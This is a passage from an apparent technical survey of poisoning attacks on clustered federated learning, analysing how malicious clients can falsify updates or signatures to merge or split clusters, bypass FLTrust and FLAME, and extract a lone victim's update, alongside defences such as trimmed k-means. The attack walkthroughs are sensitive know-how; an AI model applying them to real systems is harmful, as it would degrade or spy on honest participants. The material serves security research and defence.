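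The server compares two signatures by the angles between them. One version uses the smallest angle between any direction in the space $\mathcal{U}_i$ spanned by client $i$'s signature and any direction in the corresponding space of client $j$:

$$A_{i,j} = \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}_i,\ w \in \mathcal{U}_j} \arccos \frac{|u^\top w|}{\|u\|\,\|w\|}$$

The other version adds up the angles between the two clients' first directions, their second directions and so on:

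$$A_{i,j} = \sum_{l=1}^{p} \arccos\big(u_{i,l}^\top\, u_{j,l}\big)$$

Vahidian and colleagues say that both measures work accurately in practice but call the sum more rigorous, because two datasets can share one direction and differ in all the others. Their numbers can't show this difference, because in every pair of datasets they list, the sum equals the smallest angle times $p$, up to rounding, which would require all $p$ angles to be the same. The sum as printed is also sensitive to sign. A singular direction and its reverse are equally valid, so two clients with identical data can upload opposite directions and appear 180° apart unless the software fixes the signs.

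The server then applies hierarchical clustering to the table of angles and stops merging at a threshold $\beta$. A very high threshold puts every client in one cluster, and a very low one leaves each client in its own cluster. Vahidian and colleagues do not prescribe a linkage rule, and they found that the choice of clustering algorithm made little difference.

As described, the matrix contains only the inputs, not their labels. Two clients with the same images but swapped labels would have nearly the same signature, so the server would group them together even without an attack. PACFL suits groups whose inputs look different. In the MIX-4 test, each client had images from one of four datasets: CIFAR-10, FMNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and USPS (handwritten digits from envelopes). PACFL found the four groups and reached 77.8% accuracy, against 76.8% for IFCA with four clusters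 and 63.7% for a single model. The smallest angle between CIFAR-10 and SVHN was 6°, while all the other pairs of datasets were between 43° and 66° apart, so the CIFAR-10 and SVHN groups should be by far the easiest to merge by mistake.

The signature is an upload that the standard protocol doesn't have, and the server cannot independently check that it comes from the client's data. The server can verify that the uploaded directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, but any client can produce such vectors without any data.

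### Why an early error stays

Neither FL+HC nor PACFL compares clients from different clusters again after the clustering step. Repeating the calculation in PACFL would not help, because the same signatures always produce the same clusters. The server would have to request new signatures, which a malicious client could falsify again. In FL+HC, another clustering step would require one more round in which all clients start from a common model.

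PACFL accepts newcomers. The server adds their signatures to the table and determines their clusters with the same threshold. Vahidian and colleagues write that this leaves the older clients' clusters unchanged, but their pseudocode reruns the clustering on all signatures, old and new. With single linkage, a newcomer within $\beta$ of two existing clusters would then merge them. Keeping the old assignments preserves any early error, but recalculating them lets attackers join later and disturb clusters that were correct.

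Vahidian and colleagues also prove that training still converges when some clients are in the wrong cluster. Their bound for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, has an additional error term, the main part of which is

$$\frac{L\eta}{2}\Big(\frac{c}{K} + 1\Big)\,U_g^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $L$ limits how quickly the gradients can change, $c$ is the number of clients in the cluster, $K$ is the number selected in each round, and $U_g$ is the largest gradient that a misplaced client can have. They conclude that misplaced clients neither bias the solution nor slow the rate of convergence. But the loss in their theorem is the sum over all clients in the cluster, including the misplaced ones. If three clients have their optimum at 0 and a misplaced fourth has its optimum at 4, training can converge to 1, which is consistent with the theorem but is not the optimum for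 any of the four. The theorem also assumes that $U_g$ is finite. Honest clients may satisfy this in practice, but a malicious client can upload a vector of any length.

The same paper's results give a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost to bad grouping when no model is poisoned. The table compares PACFL's accuracy with two extremes, one model for everyone and each client training alone. On the first four datasets, each client held only a fifth of the labels. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. All figures are average accuracies in percent, with the losses calculated from them in brackets.

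| Data | PACFL | One model for everyone | Each client alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | 97.5 | 77.3 (−20.2) | 95.9 (−1.6) |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 49.8 (−39.5) | 79.2 (−10.1) |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 53.7 (−19.4) | 32.3 (−40.8) |
| SVHN | 95.8 | 80.2 (−15.6) | 79.7 (−16.1) |
| MIX-4 | 77.8 | 63.7 (−14.2) | 55.1 (−22.8) |

An attacker would do more harm by merging the clusters on CIFAR-10 and by breaking them up on CIFAR-100. Either mistake can lower average accuracy across all clients by about 40 points, even though every client trains honestly on genuine data. An individual client could lose more.

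### How one false upload changes the tree

The linkage rule had little effect in most of the tests by Briggs and colleagues, but all their clients were honest. The rule matters a great deal when there is an attacker, as a calculated example shows. Suppose each client's update is a single number. A1, A2 and A3 upload 0, 0.9 and 2.0, and B1, B2 and B3 upload 6.0, 7.0 and 7.8. With a threshold of 2.5, all three linkage rules in the table correctly separate the A clients from the B clients. A malicious client X then uploads 3.9.

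| Linkage | Clusters with X present |
|---|---|
| Single | all seven clients together |
| Complete | {A1, A2}, {A3, X} and {B1, B2, B3} |
| Average | {A1, A2, A3}, {X} and {B1, B2, B3} |

With single linkage, X is a bridge like the one described for bipartitioning, because its distances to A3 (1.9) and B1 (2.1) are both below the threshold.

With complete linkage, X cannot make the server merge the two groups. The server merges two clusters only if their most distant members are at most $T$ apart, so two honest clients whose updates are further apart than that can't end up together, whatever the attackers upload in the clustering round. But X can still split a group. The distance from A3 to X is 1.9, while the complete-linkage distance from A3 to the cluster of A1 and A2 is 2.0, so the server pairs A3 with X first, and the pair is then too far from A1 to join the others. No honest client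 counts as misassigned, but A3 now shares a model with an attacker that supplies half of its cluster's uploads, and it would train alone if X left.

X does not affect average linkage in this example because X is almost 3 away from the average of either group. Several attackers could shift those averages, so this result is not guaranteed in general.

Briggs and colleagues recommend Manhattan distance with complete linkage when nothing is known about how the data differ. They chose this combination for accuracy and say they did not cover adversaries, but it also prevents distant groups from merging.

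An attacker can also shift the joint model before the clustering round. In the earlier two-group model with quadratic losses, pushing the joint model sideways adds the same component to both groups' updates. If 20 clients take part in the last round before clustering, one false upload of length $60D$ moves the joint model sideways by $3D$, where $D$ is half the distance between the groups' optima. The cosine similarity between the groups' updates then rises from −1 to 0.8, and a server that uses cosine distance may merge the groups. The Euclidean distance between the updates remains $2D$, because the shared component cancels when one update is subtracted from the other. In a neural network it would not cancel exactly, but cosine distance should still be easier to manipulate this way than Euclidean distance. Cosine distance was also the one that worked best for Briggs and colleagues when the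 groups had swapped labels.

For this push, an attacker has to be among the clients selected in the right round. If the server selects 20 of 100 clients at random and five of the 100 are malicious, there is a 68% chance that at least one of the five takes part in a given round. All clients take part in the clustering round itself. Colluding clients can recognize that round because the server contacts all five of them at once, which has about a one in 5,000 chance of happening in an ordinary round.

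PACFL's smallest-angle version is easier to attack. An attacker can take one direction from group A's data and one from group B's, and upload two perpendicular vectors that span the same plane. That plane contains both directions, so the false signature's smallest angle to each group is zero, however different their data are. With single linkage, one such signature merges the groups at any threshold. The attacker needs a sample of each group's kind of data, but a public dataset may be enough.

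It is harder to merge two groups with a false signature when the distance between signatures is the sum of the angles between their directions. Suppose each signature has two directions, and group A's are at right angles to group B's, so the groups are 180° apart. A false signature with A's first direction and B's second is 90° from each group. Under single linkage, it merges them only if the threshold $\beta$ is at least 90°. A lower threshold requires more attackers with signatures in between.

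In PACFL, each client also reports its cluster number when it uploads a model, and the server averages the models reported for the same cluster. If the server relies on these reports, a malicious client can poison any cluster it chooses, as in IFCA, without falsifying its signature. The server could prevent this by checking each report against its own list of cluster assignments. A client could still exaggerate the size of its dataset, as in ordinary federated averaging.

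### The attacks of Vo and colleagues

Vo and colleagues developed two attacks, Cluster-U-M and Cluster-U-D, specifically for clustered federated learning. Both first mix clients with different data distributions in one cluster, then exploit and enlarge client drift. Drift also occurs without attackers, but it does little harm when all members of a cluster have the same distribution, because their optima are close together. In a mixed cluster, honest clients keep pulling the model in different directions however long they train.

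Mixing also makes false uploads harder to recognize and more powerful. Suppose a cluster has six honest clients with their optimum at 0 and one attacker. Each honest client trains to its optimum, and the server takes the median of the seven uploads. The median is 0 whatever the attacker uploads. If three of the honest clients have their optimum at 4 instead, any value from 0 to 4 that the attacker uploads becomes the median. An upload of 4 looks exactly like an honest client's, but it gives the three clients with their optimum at 0 a model that is useless to them. By alternating between 0 and 4, the attacker can harm each half of the honest clients in every other round. This example illustrates why the order of the stages matters and does not reconstruct either attack.

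These attacks require much less information than the bridging attacks calculated for bipartitioning, the strongest of which relied on the current updates of honest clients. The attackers need no knowledge of the defence or the honest clients, but they do have the models they receive, their own data and each other's updates. In *Little is Enough*, an earlier attack on ordinary federated learning described in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), the attacker first trains normally on the data of the clients it controls to learn what normal updates look like. In a clustered system, the attacker may also learn from those clients how the groups differ. If an attacker takes over ten clients at random from a large population with four equal groups, there is a 78% chance that they include at least one member of every group.

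The attackers need to succeed in only one clustering step in the first stage, but in the second they have to influence training over many rounds, where many attacks lose much of their effect. According to Xie and colleagues, malicious clients in earlier attacks coordinate within a round but not across rounds, so their effects partly cancel out. A fixed cluster should make coordination across rounds easier, because the attackers train with the same honest clients in every round.

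### What the reported figures measure

Vo and colleagues tested both attacks at small and large scale. Their highest figures are the 54% of clients harmed and the 48% loss of accuracy mentioned earlier. With only 0.1% of clients malicious, around 4% still became victims. Their abstract uses "compromise" for both the 54% of clients that the attack harms and the 0.1% that the attacker controls.

The first two figures are maxima over the tests for both attacks and both clustering methods, so a typical result could be well below either. How serious the 54% figure is depends on how much accuracy a client must lose to count as a victim. If the threshold were ten points, 54% would be very serious. Accuracy also varies between runs without any attack, so a threshold close to zero would count many clients as victims because of random variation. In PACFL's tests with a fifth of the labels per client,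 the standard deviation of the average over all clients was 0.08 to 0.41 points over three runs, and individual clients probably varied much more. The 48% loss could be in percentage points, which would take a client from 60% accuracy to 12%, or relative to the starting accuracy, which would take it to about 31%.

The result with 0.1% malicious clients is the most striking because it makes the attack look practical. The attack harmed 4% of clients, or about 40 honest clients for each malicious one. It may not have disrupted the grouping, however. If a thousand clients formed 25 clusters of 40, one attacker could produce about the same result by joining a cluster and ruining its model. Harm to 54% of clients is harder to explain this way. With four equal clusters, attackers would have to harm clients in at least three of them, but a clustering step that wrongly merged several groups could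 expose all of those clients to the same few attackers.

To separate the effect of disrupted clustering from that of poisoned models, an experiment needs one run in which the attackers disrupt the clustering and then behave honestly, and another in which they leave the clustering alone and poison only the models. The misassignment rate after the clustering step would show whether the attackers had disrupted the clustering.

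Despite these reservations, the results are the best available evidence that poisoning can seriously harm clustered federated learning. The tests covered two published methods and did not give the attackers unrealistic knowledge. However, the results come from one research team, and a limited search found no replication or follow-up study.

### FLTrust and FLAME

Vo and colleagues also tested their attacks against two well-known defences. The attacks still harmed up to 38% of clients under FL+HC, with accuracy losses of between 18% and 38%. Measuring how much the defences helped would require the undefended results for FL+HC alone, because the undefended maxima of 54% and 48% also cover PACFL.

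FLTrust relies on a small, clean dataset that the server owns. In every round, the server trains the model on this dataset and obtains its own update $g_0$. Each client's update $g_i$ receives a trust score based on its direction:

$$s_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_0)\big)$$

The server rescales every client's update to the length of the server's own update, $g_0$, then averages them, weighted by the trust scores. An update that points away from $g_0$ gets no weight, and making an update longer doesn't increase its influence.

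FLAME is designed to defend against backdoors and needs no clean data. The server calculates the cosine distances between the clients' models and looks for a dense cluster that contains more than half of the models. It discards the rest, shortens unusually long updates to the median length and adds a little random noise to the average.

Both defences assume that honest updates broadly agree, which clustering is supposed to ensure. Vo and colleagues describe this as the main idea of methods such as FL+HC and PACFL, which sort clients with different distributions into uniform groups so that techniques made for uniform data can be used within each group. An attack on the grouping removes the uniformity that those techniques depend on.

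An attack can put clients from groups A and B in the same cluster even though their updates point in opposite directions. If the server's clean data resemble A's, FLTrust then gives every update from B a trust score of zero. The cluster's model therefore suits A, but B's clients receive it too, so the attack harms them even if FLTrust excludes every attacker. The server could in principle hold a separate clean dataset for each distribution, but it would have to know the distributions in advance, and clustering is normally how it finds them.

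FLAME's majority rule can help the attackers. In a mixed cluster with five clients from A and four from B, FLAME keeps the five and discards the four. If two attackers join and upload models close to B's, B's side has six of the eleven clients, and FLAME discards the five honest clients from A. The attackers then supply a third of the accepted uploads. The attackers cannot make their uploads very long, but they can repeat the attack in every round.

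Newer defences for a single global model often need an honest majority too. *SRFed* (2026) groups encrypted models layer by layer and rejects the group whose members are less similar to their centre. Its robustness guarantee holds only if most clients are honest, and in a clustered system that would have to be true in every cluster. The proof also assumes that malicious and honest models diverge more with each iteration, so they would be hardest to tell apart in the early rounds, when FL+HC forms its clusters. PACFL forms its clusters before there are any models to compare.

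Robust rules have trouble with differing data even when the server has not been misled. Li and colleagues found that all the schemes they tested became significantly worse when the clients' data differed. Some failed even without attackers, probably because they discard unusual honest updates, a problem that Zhang and colleagues also describe. Attackers can also exploit these differences. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) presents a backdoor attack that does so using a single pre-trained model that already contains the backdoor. The attack targets ordinary federated learning, but a wrongly mixed cluster has the same differences in data.

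Timing is also a problem, because FLTrust and FLAME act when the server combines the updates. FL+HC has already fixed cluster membership by the time each cluster trains separately. In PACFL, neither defense checks the signatures that determine the clusters.

### Falsified data instead of falsified parameters

Chen, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024) also study attacks that make the clustering fail in *A Method for Abnormal Detection and Poisoned Data Recovery*, but their attacker tampers with the clients' data. To find clients with abnormal data, their defence compares differences in the images' pixel values with two thresholds and checks a watermark. A second, self-embedding watermark hides information about each image within the image itself, so that the method can locate and restore altered regions. Chen and colleagues report that, in simulations, the method identified the abnormal clients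 accurately, restored heavily altered images with high quality and kept the clustering intact.

The approach is suited to cases where an outsider has altered an honest client's data and the client wants to recover the original. The watermarks must be added before the attack, and the method works only on images. It could help PACFL in such cases, because a client that had restored its images would also compute the correct signature.

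Watermarking the images offers little protection against the attacks of Vo and colleagues, in which the client itself is malicious. Such a client can keep its images and watermarks intact and upload a vector unrelated to them. To detect this, the server would need proof that the client calculated its upload from the verified images, which a watermark cannot provide.

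## Harm that average accuracy does not show

Average accuracy can stay high while a few clients' models lose nearly all their accuracy. It also does not measure privacy, damage that remains after the attackers leave, or the resources that extra models use.

### Large losses for a few clients

Suppose 1,000 clients each have 90% accuracy, and an attack lowers the accuracy of 40 of them by 40 percentage points. Average accuracy falls by 1.6 points, the same as if every client had lost 1.6 points. Vo and colleagues report about the same share of victims for their smallest attack, but the 40-point loss is an assumption.

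| Accuracy in percent | No attack | 40 clients lose 40 points | All clients lose 1.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 90.0 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Median | 90.0 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| Fifth percentile | 90.0 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| Average of the worst tenth | 90.0 | 74.0 | 88.4 |
| Worst client | 90.0 | 50.0 | 88.4 |

Median and fifth-percentile accuracy do not show the concentrated attack at all, because fewer than 5% of clients are victims. The average accuracy of the worst tenth of clients drops by 16 points. This average is a better warning sign than the accuracy of the single worst client, which may be low for reasons unrelated to an attack.

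An average weighted by data size can show even less of the harm. Clustered methods typically weight each client's loss by its share of all the data, as *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* notes. If an evaluation used the same weights and each victim had a tenth as much data as the other clients, average accuracy would fall by less than 0.2 points.

Members of small groups are the most exposed. Attackers need fewer false clients to dominate a small cluster, as the bound for IFCA's smallest cluster showed, and when an attack merges a small group with a large one, the small group is harmed more. Suppose the merged groups have 90 and 10 equally weighted clients, and a client's loss is the squared distance between the model and its group's optimum. The joint model is a tenth of the way from the large group's optimum to the small group's. It is nine times as far from the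 small group's optimum as from the large group's, so the small group's loss is 81 times as high. The average loss over all 100 clients is only a ninth of the small group's loss.

These figures are calculated, but *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* reports related measurements of how often a backdoor worked on individual clients' models. With 0.5% of clients compromised, it worked more than 70% of the time on 15% of the honest clients, even under robust training. On FEMNIST, the success rate was 98.5% for the most affected 1% of clients and 31.6% for the less affected half. Clients whose data resembled the attackers' were at higher risk. The attack hardly changed accuracy on clean inputs, so even checking every client's ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed it.

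The tests covered ordinary federated learning and personalised methods, which adapt a shared model to each client. The paper argues that personalised methods generalise to clustering but does not test clustered systems. A limited search found no attack results broken down by the size of the victims' groups.

### Errors that later splits inherit

In bipartitioning, each split divides the members of a single cluster, so two clients separated by an early split never train together again. Suppose 20 clients form four groups, A to D, with five clients each. The first split should put A and B on one side and C and D on the other, but an attack moves two of A's clients to the wrong side. Even if every later split is correct, the server ends up with five clusters, with one each for B, C and D, one for three of A's clients, and one for A's other two.

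The two A clients count as misassigned after the first split but not at the end, when they form their own cluster. The misassignment rate therefore returns to zero, while the adjusted Rand index stays at 0.90 because A is still split between two clusters. An experimenter who checked only the purity of the final clusters would conclude that the attack had failed.

This persistence arises because the protocol has no merging step, and nobody seems to have measured how much it lowers accuracy. Some clustered methods don't have this problem. Ben Ali and colleagues describe StoCFL, which merges clusters that are close together, and FlexCFL and FedDrift, which let clients move between clusters.

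### Stored false updates and new clients

A wrong or manipulated split can also affect clients that join later. In the method of Sattler and colleagues, the server keeps a parameter tree whose root represents the whole original population, and each split adds two branches. At each node, the server stores a list of the cluster's members and the model on which their joint training converged. On each branch, it stores the updates from the clients on that side. When a new client arrives, the server sends it down the branch at each split that holds the stored update most similar to its own.

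Only the best match on each branch counts, so one false update can outweigh all the honest ones. Suppose all updates lie in a plane, with A's three clients at 0°, 10° and 20° and B's at 180°, 190° and 200°. Four attackers upload very short vectors at 60°, 90°, 120° and 150°. The merging procedure first joins neighboring clients within each group, which are 10° apart, and then links the attackers to each other and to B in steps of 30°. This leaves two clusters, one with A's clients and one with B's clients and the attackers, separated by the 40° between A's last client and the nearest attacker.

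Every honest client is now in the right cluster. The honest clients' angles can come from a relative noise of 0.17, so 0.2 is a sensible setting for $\gamma_{max}$. The split passes the server's acceptance test at that setting, because the acceptance quantity is sin 20°, or 0.34, which is above 0.2.

The attackers then leave, but their updates stay in the tree. Three new clients arrive, all with data from A's distribution. The table shows the highest similarity the server finds for each client.

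| Newcomer's update | On A's branch | On B's branch | On B's branch without the false updates | Newcomer joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 1.00 | 0.71 | −0.97 | A |
| 35° | 0.97 | 0.91 | −0.82 | A |
| 45° | 0.91 | 0.97 | −0.71 | B |

The third newcomer joins B's cluster because of the false update at 60°. Its own update is 35° away from A's true direction, which requires relative noise of at least 0.57. A client with few examples could plausibly have that much noise, and such a client depends most on a good shared model. Once there, its honest uploads also pull B's model towards A's data.

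Expelling the attackers would not have helped unless the server had also deleted their stored updates. Comparing newcomers with each branch's average would be safer in this example, since very short vectors hardly affect an average. An attacker could distort an average too, but only by uploading longer vectors, which are easier to limit. According to Ben Ali and colleagues, FlexCFL places newcomers by their similarity to existing clusters' aggregates.

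Sattler and colleagues suggest that clients could switch between the specialised model at the end of their path in the tree and the more general ones above it, which would be a partial remedy. In the earlier example of swapped digits, a misplaced client would have 80% accuracy on the other group's model, while the best joint model averages 90%. If the client tested both on its own data and used the better one, it might therefore recover about half of its lost accuracy. The published experiments include no clients that join late, so both the attack and this remedy are untested.

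### What a small cluster reveals

Averaging gives each client some privacy, because the other members of its cluster can work out only the average update from the models they receive. But if $f$ of a cluster's $n$ equally weighted members collude, they can multiply the average by $n$ and subtract their own updates to get the sum of the other $n-f$ updates. If the cluster has only one honest client, that sum is the client's exact update.

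An attacker can create such a cluster. In the earlier example with complete linkage, attacker X ended up in a cluster with A3 alone. If A3 then uploads an update of 0.3 and X uploads 0, the model changes by 0.15, and X can double this to obtain A3's update. Secure aggregation and the secret reordering of parameters protect updates from the server, but not from other members of the cluster. X can still do the calculation because it needs only the sum of the updates and knows the order of the parameters.

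A single update can reveal information about a client's data. Sattler and colleagues note that some parameters in a network's last layer typically carry information about how often each label occurs in the training data, and they cite several attacks that infer a client's inputs from its updates. Zuziak, Pellungrini and Rinzivillo (2025) write in *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning* that clustering creates a substantial privacy risk when it singles out a client, but they leave the connection between correct clustering and privacy attacks to later studies. Recovering an update from a cluster of two takes only simple arithmetic, but how much an attacker could learn from that update in a real clustered system is unknown.

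An attacker may also want access to a particular cluster's model. In IFCA, this requires no attack because every participant receives all $k$ models. In bipartitioning, FL+HC and PACFL, clients normally receive only their own cluster's model, so an attacker has to mislead the server to get another cluster's model.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Find a Scapegoat*, study malicious clients that use poisoning to find out whether a particular example was in the training data, an attack called membership inference. In ordinary federated learning, their attack was more accurate when the clients' data were alike. Clustering puts similar clients together, so an attacker inside a well-formed cluster might infer membership more easily, but the study did not test clusters.

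Cluster membership can itself be sensitive. If one cluster consists of phones whose owners write in a minority language, anyone who learns that a phone belongs to it also learns something about its owner. *EBS-CFL* argues that attackers could use cluster membership as extra information for inference attacks, so it hides membership from the server. The paper does not measure this risk.

In PACFL, the server learns a lot about the clients even when nobody attacks, and clustering them correctly does not reduce the resulting privacy risk. Ben Ali and colleagues divide the metadata that clients share into three risk levels and put PACFL's signatures in the highest, because attackers may be able to reconstruct inputs from such compressed data.

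### Clusters without an honest majority

Robust aggregation rules usually need an honest majority, which a small cluster can easily lose. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) tests training without one, using a single global model and ten clients, five of them malicious. Some attackers flip labels and others flip the signs of their updates. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent.

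| Data | Plain average, flipped labels | Trimmed mean, no attack | Trimmed mean, flipped labels | Trimmed mean, flipped signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.8 | 66.4 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| FMNIST | 38.2 | 89.2 | 37.2 | 10.0 |
| MNIST | 36.7 | 98.4 | 34.7 | 10.1 |

The trimmed mean was no better than plain averaging against flipped labels on two of the three datasets, and only slightly better on CIFAR-10. Sign flipping reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing, or far below it on CIFAR-10. The paper's own defence, which clusters clients by loss, kept CIFAR-10 accuracy at about 65% under both attacks, so a defence can still help without an honest majority.

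Once clusters train separately, a cluster with five honest and five malicious members is in much the same position as the ten clients in this experiment, which did not use clustering. The results are therefore reasonable evidence of what happens inside such a cluster, but they don't measure how often attackers would manage to create one.

A small cluster also makes it easier to plant a backdoor. In each round of the attack from *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, every compromised client uploads a scaled difference between the attackers' backdoored model $X$ and the current model. The scaling factor is random, between 0 and 1, to make the uploads harder to recognise. Suppose the factor is always 1, the server takes a plain average, and the honest clients' updates are close to zero because training has settled. Five attackers among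 1,000 clients then move the model 0.5% of the remaining distance towards $X$ per round and need about 139 rounds to get halfway. If the same five attackers are in a cluster of ten clients, they get halfway in one round.

However, the honest members of a correct cluster should resist the attack better than an equally large random group, because their data are uniform. The paper finds that the attack needs fewer compromised clients when the honest clients' data are more diverse. Diverse clients send scattered updates that partly cancel, while the attackers' updates all point the same way. If the attackers also manage to mix the clusters, they remove the protection that uniform data provide while keeping their large share of the uploads. No published experiment seems to separate the effect of data uniformity from the effect of the attackers' share.

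### Why the server may not notice

The server has no true grouping to compare its clusters with, and the clients often don't know the groups either. Zuziak and colleagues give the example of insurance companies that want a joint risk model. The companies may not know whether their markets are too different for a single model, or which grouping would help.

The server can still observe the number of clusters, their sizes and the clients' movements, but all of these have innocent explanations too.

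| Observation | Possible attack | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| There are more clusters than expected | False uploads triggered splits | The clients have more distributions than expected |
| Updates stay large but no split passes the test | False uploads link two groups | Small datasets make the updates noisy |
| A cluster contains one client | A false split isolated it | Its data are rare |
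| Clients leave for another cluster | Attackers poisoned their old model | Their data have changed |

Defences have trouble telling attackers from honest clients with rare data. Even without rare clients, the clusters change during normal operation. Ben Ali and colleagues note that the updates and losses used for clustering vary from round to round, so honest clients can end up in unsuitable clusters. They also describe FlexCFL, which compares a client's previous and current data distributions and treats the client as a newcomer if the two differ greatly. In a system that expects such changes, a client's sudden move to another cluster is weak evidence of an attack.

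A drop in accuracy is ambiguous for the same reason. Experimenters can compare an attacked run with an otherwise identical run without attackers, but the operator of a real system has only one run. Accuracy can also collapse without any attack, as the FL+HC tests showed.

Measuring how much data vary when nothing is wrong could reduce some of this uncertainty. In *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions*, each client calculates the distance between its own training and validation data, which should come from the same distribution. The server subtracts this baseline from the client's distance to another client and groups the two only if the result is below a tolerance in both directions. Comparing updates alone does not provide such a baseline. But the clients calculate it themselves, so a malicious client can report a false one.

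A victim may be able to notice the damage more easily than the server can. It can compare its cluster's model with an older joint model or with one it trained alone. If the cluster's model does worse, something is probably wrong with the cluster, though the comparison does not identify the cause. A client with very little data cannot make this comparison reliably, and testing on ordinary data would not reveal a backdoor.

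### The cost of needless clusters

Even a split that does not reduce accuracy uses resources. In bipartitioning, each split adds two nodes to the parameter tree, and the server stores a model for every node. A server with four final clusters therefore keeps seven models, and one with ten keeps nineteen. Clients still train only one model at a time, but a false split can delay correct splits, as when the server has to split off attackers one at a time.

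The stored updates can take up much more space than the models. Each time the server splits a cluster, it stores one update for every client in that cluster. If false splits removed one client at a time from a population of 1,000 until every client was alone, the server would store 500,499 updates, or about two terabytes for a model with a million parameters at four bytes each. If each split instead divided a cluster in half, the server would store only about 10,000 updates, or 40 gigabytes. No published experiment comes near the first case, but it shows that storage depends on how the clusters are divided as well as on the number of splits.

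Blocking a split also makes more work for the server. As long as the conditions for a split hold, the server compares all the clients and reruns the merging procedure every round. Sattler and colleagues give a running time proportional to the cube of the number of clients, so ten times as many clients means about a thousand times as much work. They expect this to be negligible for a powerful server, which seems reasonable for their 20 clients but less so for many thousands.

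In IFCA, attackers cannot add clusters because the operator fixes $k$ in advance, but they can make existing ones useless. If they drive all honest clients out of a cluster, every participant still downloads that cluster's model and calculates a loss for it each round. Ben Ali and colleagues note that downloading and testing several models can already be a problem for clients with limited resources.

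Encryption increases the computation and communication that unnecessary clusters require. In *EBS-CFL*, each client's computation grows with the square of the number of clusters, and its communication grows at least linearly. An operator who doubles the number of clusters as a precaution therefore quadruples each client's computation.

Clustering once takes less time than clustering repeatedly. The method in *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* increased total running time by about 9% compared with no clustering, roughly the time of one additional training round. That figure comes from tests without repeated attacks on the grouping. If an operator clustered again whenever it suspected an attack, it would add this time each time.

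## Defences for the clustering step

A defence for the clustering step has to limit the effect of false uploads on the groups without removing honest clients whose data are rare. This is hard because malicious clients and honest clients with rare data can both look like outliers. *Robust Clustered Federated Learning with Bootstrap Median-of-Means* lists minority clients with unusual behaviour and malicious clients as possible sources of outliers.

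### Rare clients and attackers can look the same

Suppose 90 of 100 clients have data from the same distribution and upload updates near 0. Five honest clients with rare data upload updates near 10, and five colluding attackers upload updates near −10. The two small groups have the same size, spread and distance from the majority, so a rule that uses only the distances between uploads must either remove both or keep both.

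If the server removes both groups, the five rare clients lose the model that clustering was supposed to give them. If it keeps both, the attackers train a model that no honest client uses, much as they do when unmodified bipartitioning isolates them. Keeping small groups is therefore the better choice as long as the attackers stay apart. But the attackers can also upload values near 10, which puts them in the same group as the rare clients. They would be only five of 95 clients in the large group, but they make up half of this group of ten, so a median no longer protects the rare clients.

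Many filters for a single global model resolve the ambiguity by trusting the majority. *GShield* (2025), a defence against targeted data poisoning, clusters updates by cosine similarity and assumes that the dominant dense cluster is benign. Over several rounds, it records the mean and variance of the similarities in that cluster and uses them as a baseline for judging later updates. Trusting the dominant cluster is an assumption about the clients' data distributions, although *GShield* claims to need none. In the example, this assumption would count against the rare clients as much as against the attackers.

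To tell the two groups apart, the server needs information beyond the uploads, such as clean data from the rare distribution or a few clients it already trusts. Without this information, a defence can still limit how far false uploads move the clusters.

### Trimmed k-means on locally trained models

Ghosh, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment*, propose a method with three stages.

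1. Each client trains a model on its own data until it fits them as well as possible, then uploads it.
2. The server sorts these models into $K$ clusters.
3. Each cluster trains jointly, using a trimmed mean or another robust rule to combine the updates.

Ordinary k-means alternates between assigning every model to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its members. The trimmed version changes how the centre is calculated. The server first finds the members' geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to them, and then averages only the models inside a ball around that point.

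A small example shows how trimming protects the grouping. Group A has models at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and group B has models at 9, 10 and 11. Two attackers upload −30. The server wants two clusters and starts with centres at 0 and 10, so the attackers join A. Under ordinary k-means, A's centre moves to the average of its cluster, −8.57. The client at 1 is now closer to B's centre and moves to B. This shifts B's centre to 7.75 and A's to −10.17, and A's other four honest clients then move too. All eight honest clients end up in one cluster and the attackers in the other. With trimming and a radius of 3, the server averages only the models within 3 of the cluster's median. The median of A's cluster is −0.5, so only A's five honest models are averaged, the centre stays at 0, and no honest client changes cluster.

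When trimming, the server leaves the attackers' models out when it calculates the centre but still assigns them to the nearest cluster, so two of the seven members of A's cluster are malicious. Ghosh and colleagues rely on the third stage to handle them. In the worst case, all the attackers join the smallest cluster, and the guarantee requires them to make up less than half of it. With ten equal clusters, the attackers must again make up less than about 9.1% of all clients.

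The clustering stage can tolerate far fewer attackers when the models have many parameters. Honest models with $d$ parameters and noise $\sigma$ in each are typically about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from their centre, so the ball needs a radius of that order, and an attacker just inside it can pull the average a long way. The guarantee for trimmed k-means therefore holds only if the attackers' share of a cluster is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{d}$. If the constant were 1, the limit would be 1% for 10,000 parameters and 0.1% for a million. This is consistent with simulations by Tao and colleagues, in which the three-stage method did worst with many parameters. A more elaborate filter removes outliers using the models' covariance and tolerates an attacker share of up to one sixteenth at any $d$, but the proof covers only two clusters with opposite centres. All these guarantees also need reasonable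 starting clusters.

When each client has plenty of data, the server can instead use a simple distance threshold, because models from the same group are then close together. But if the server treats every chain of close models as one cluster, as single linkage does, an attacker could join two groups by submitting false models spaced between them.

In simulations with 100 clients and five clusters, ordinary k-means settled at a misclustering rate of 0.4, while the rate for trimmed k-means fell quickly. The attackers generated their data from coefficients up to three times too large, which made their models outliers. The server started with 60% of the honest clients assigned to the correct clusters.

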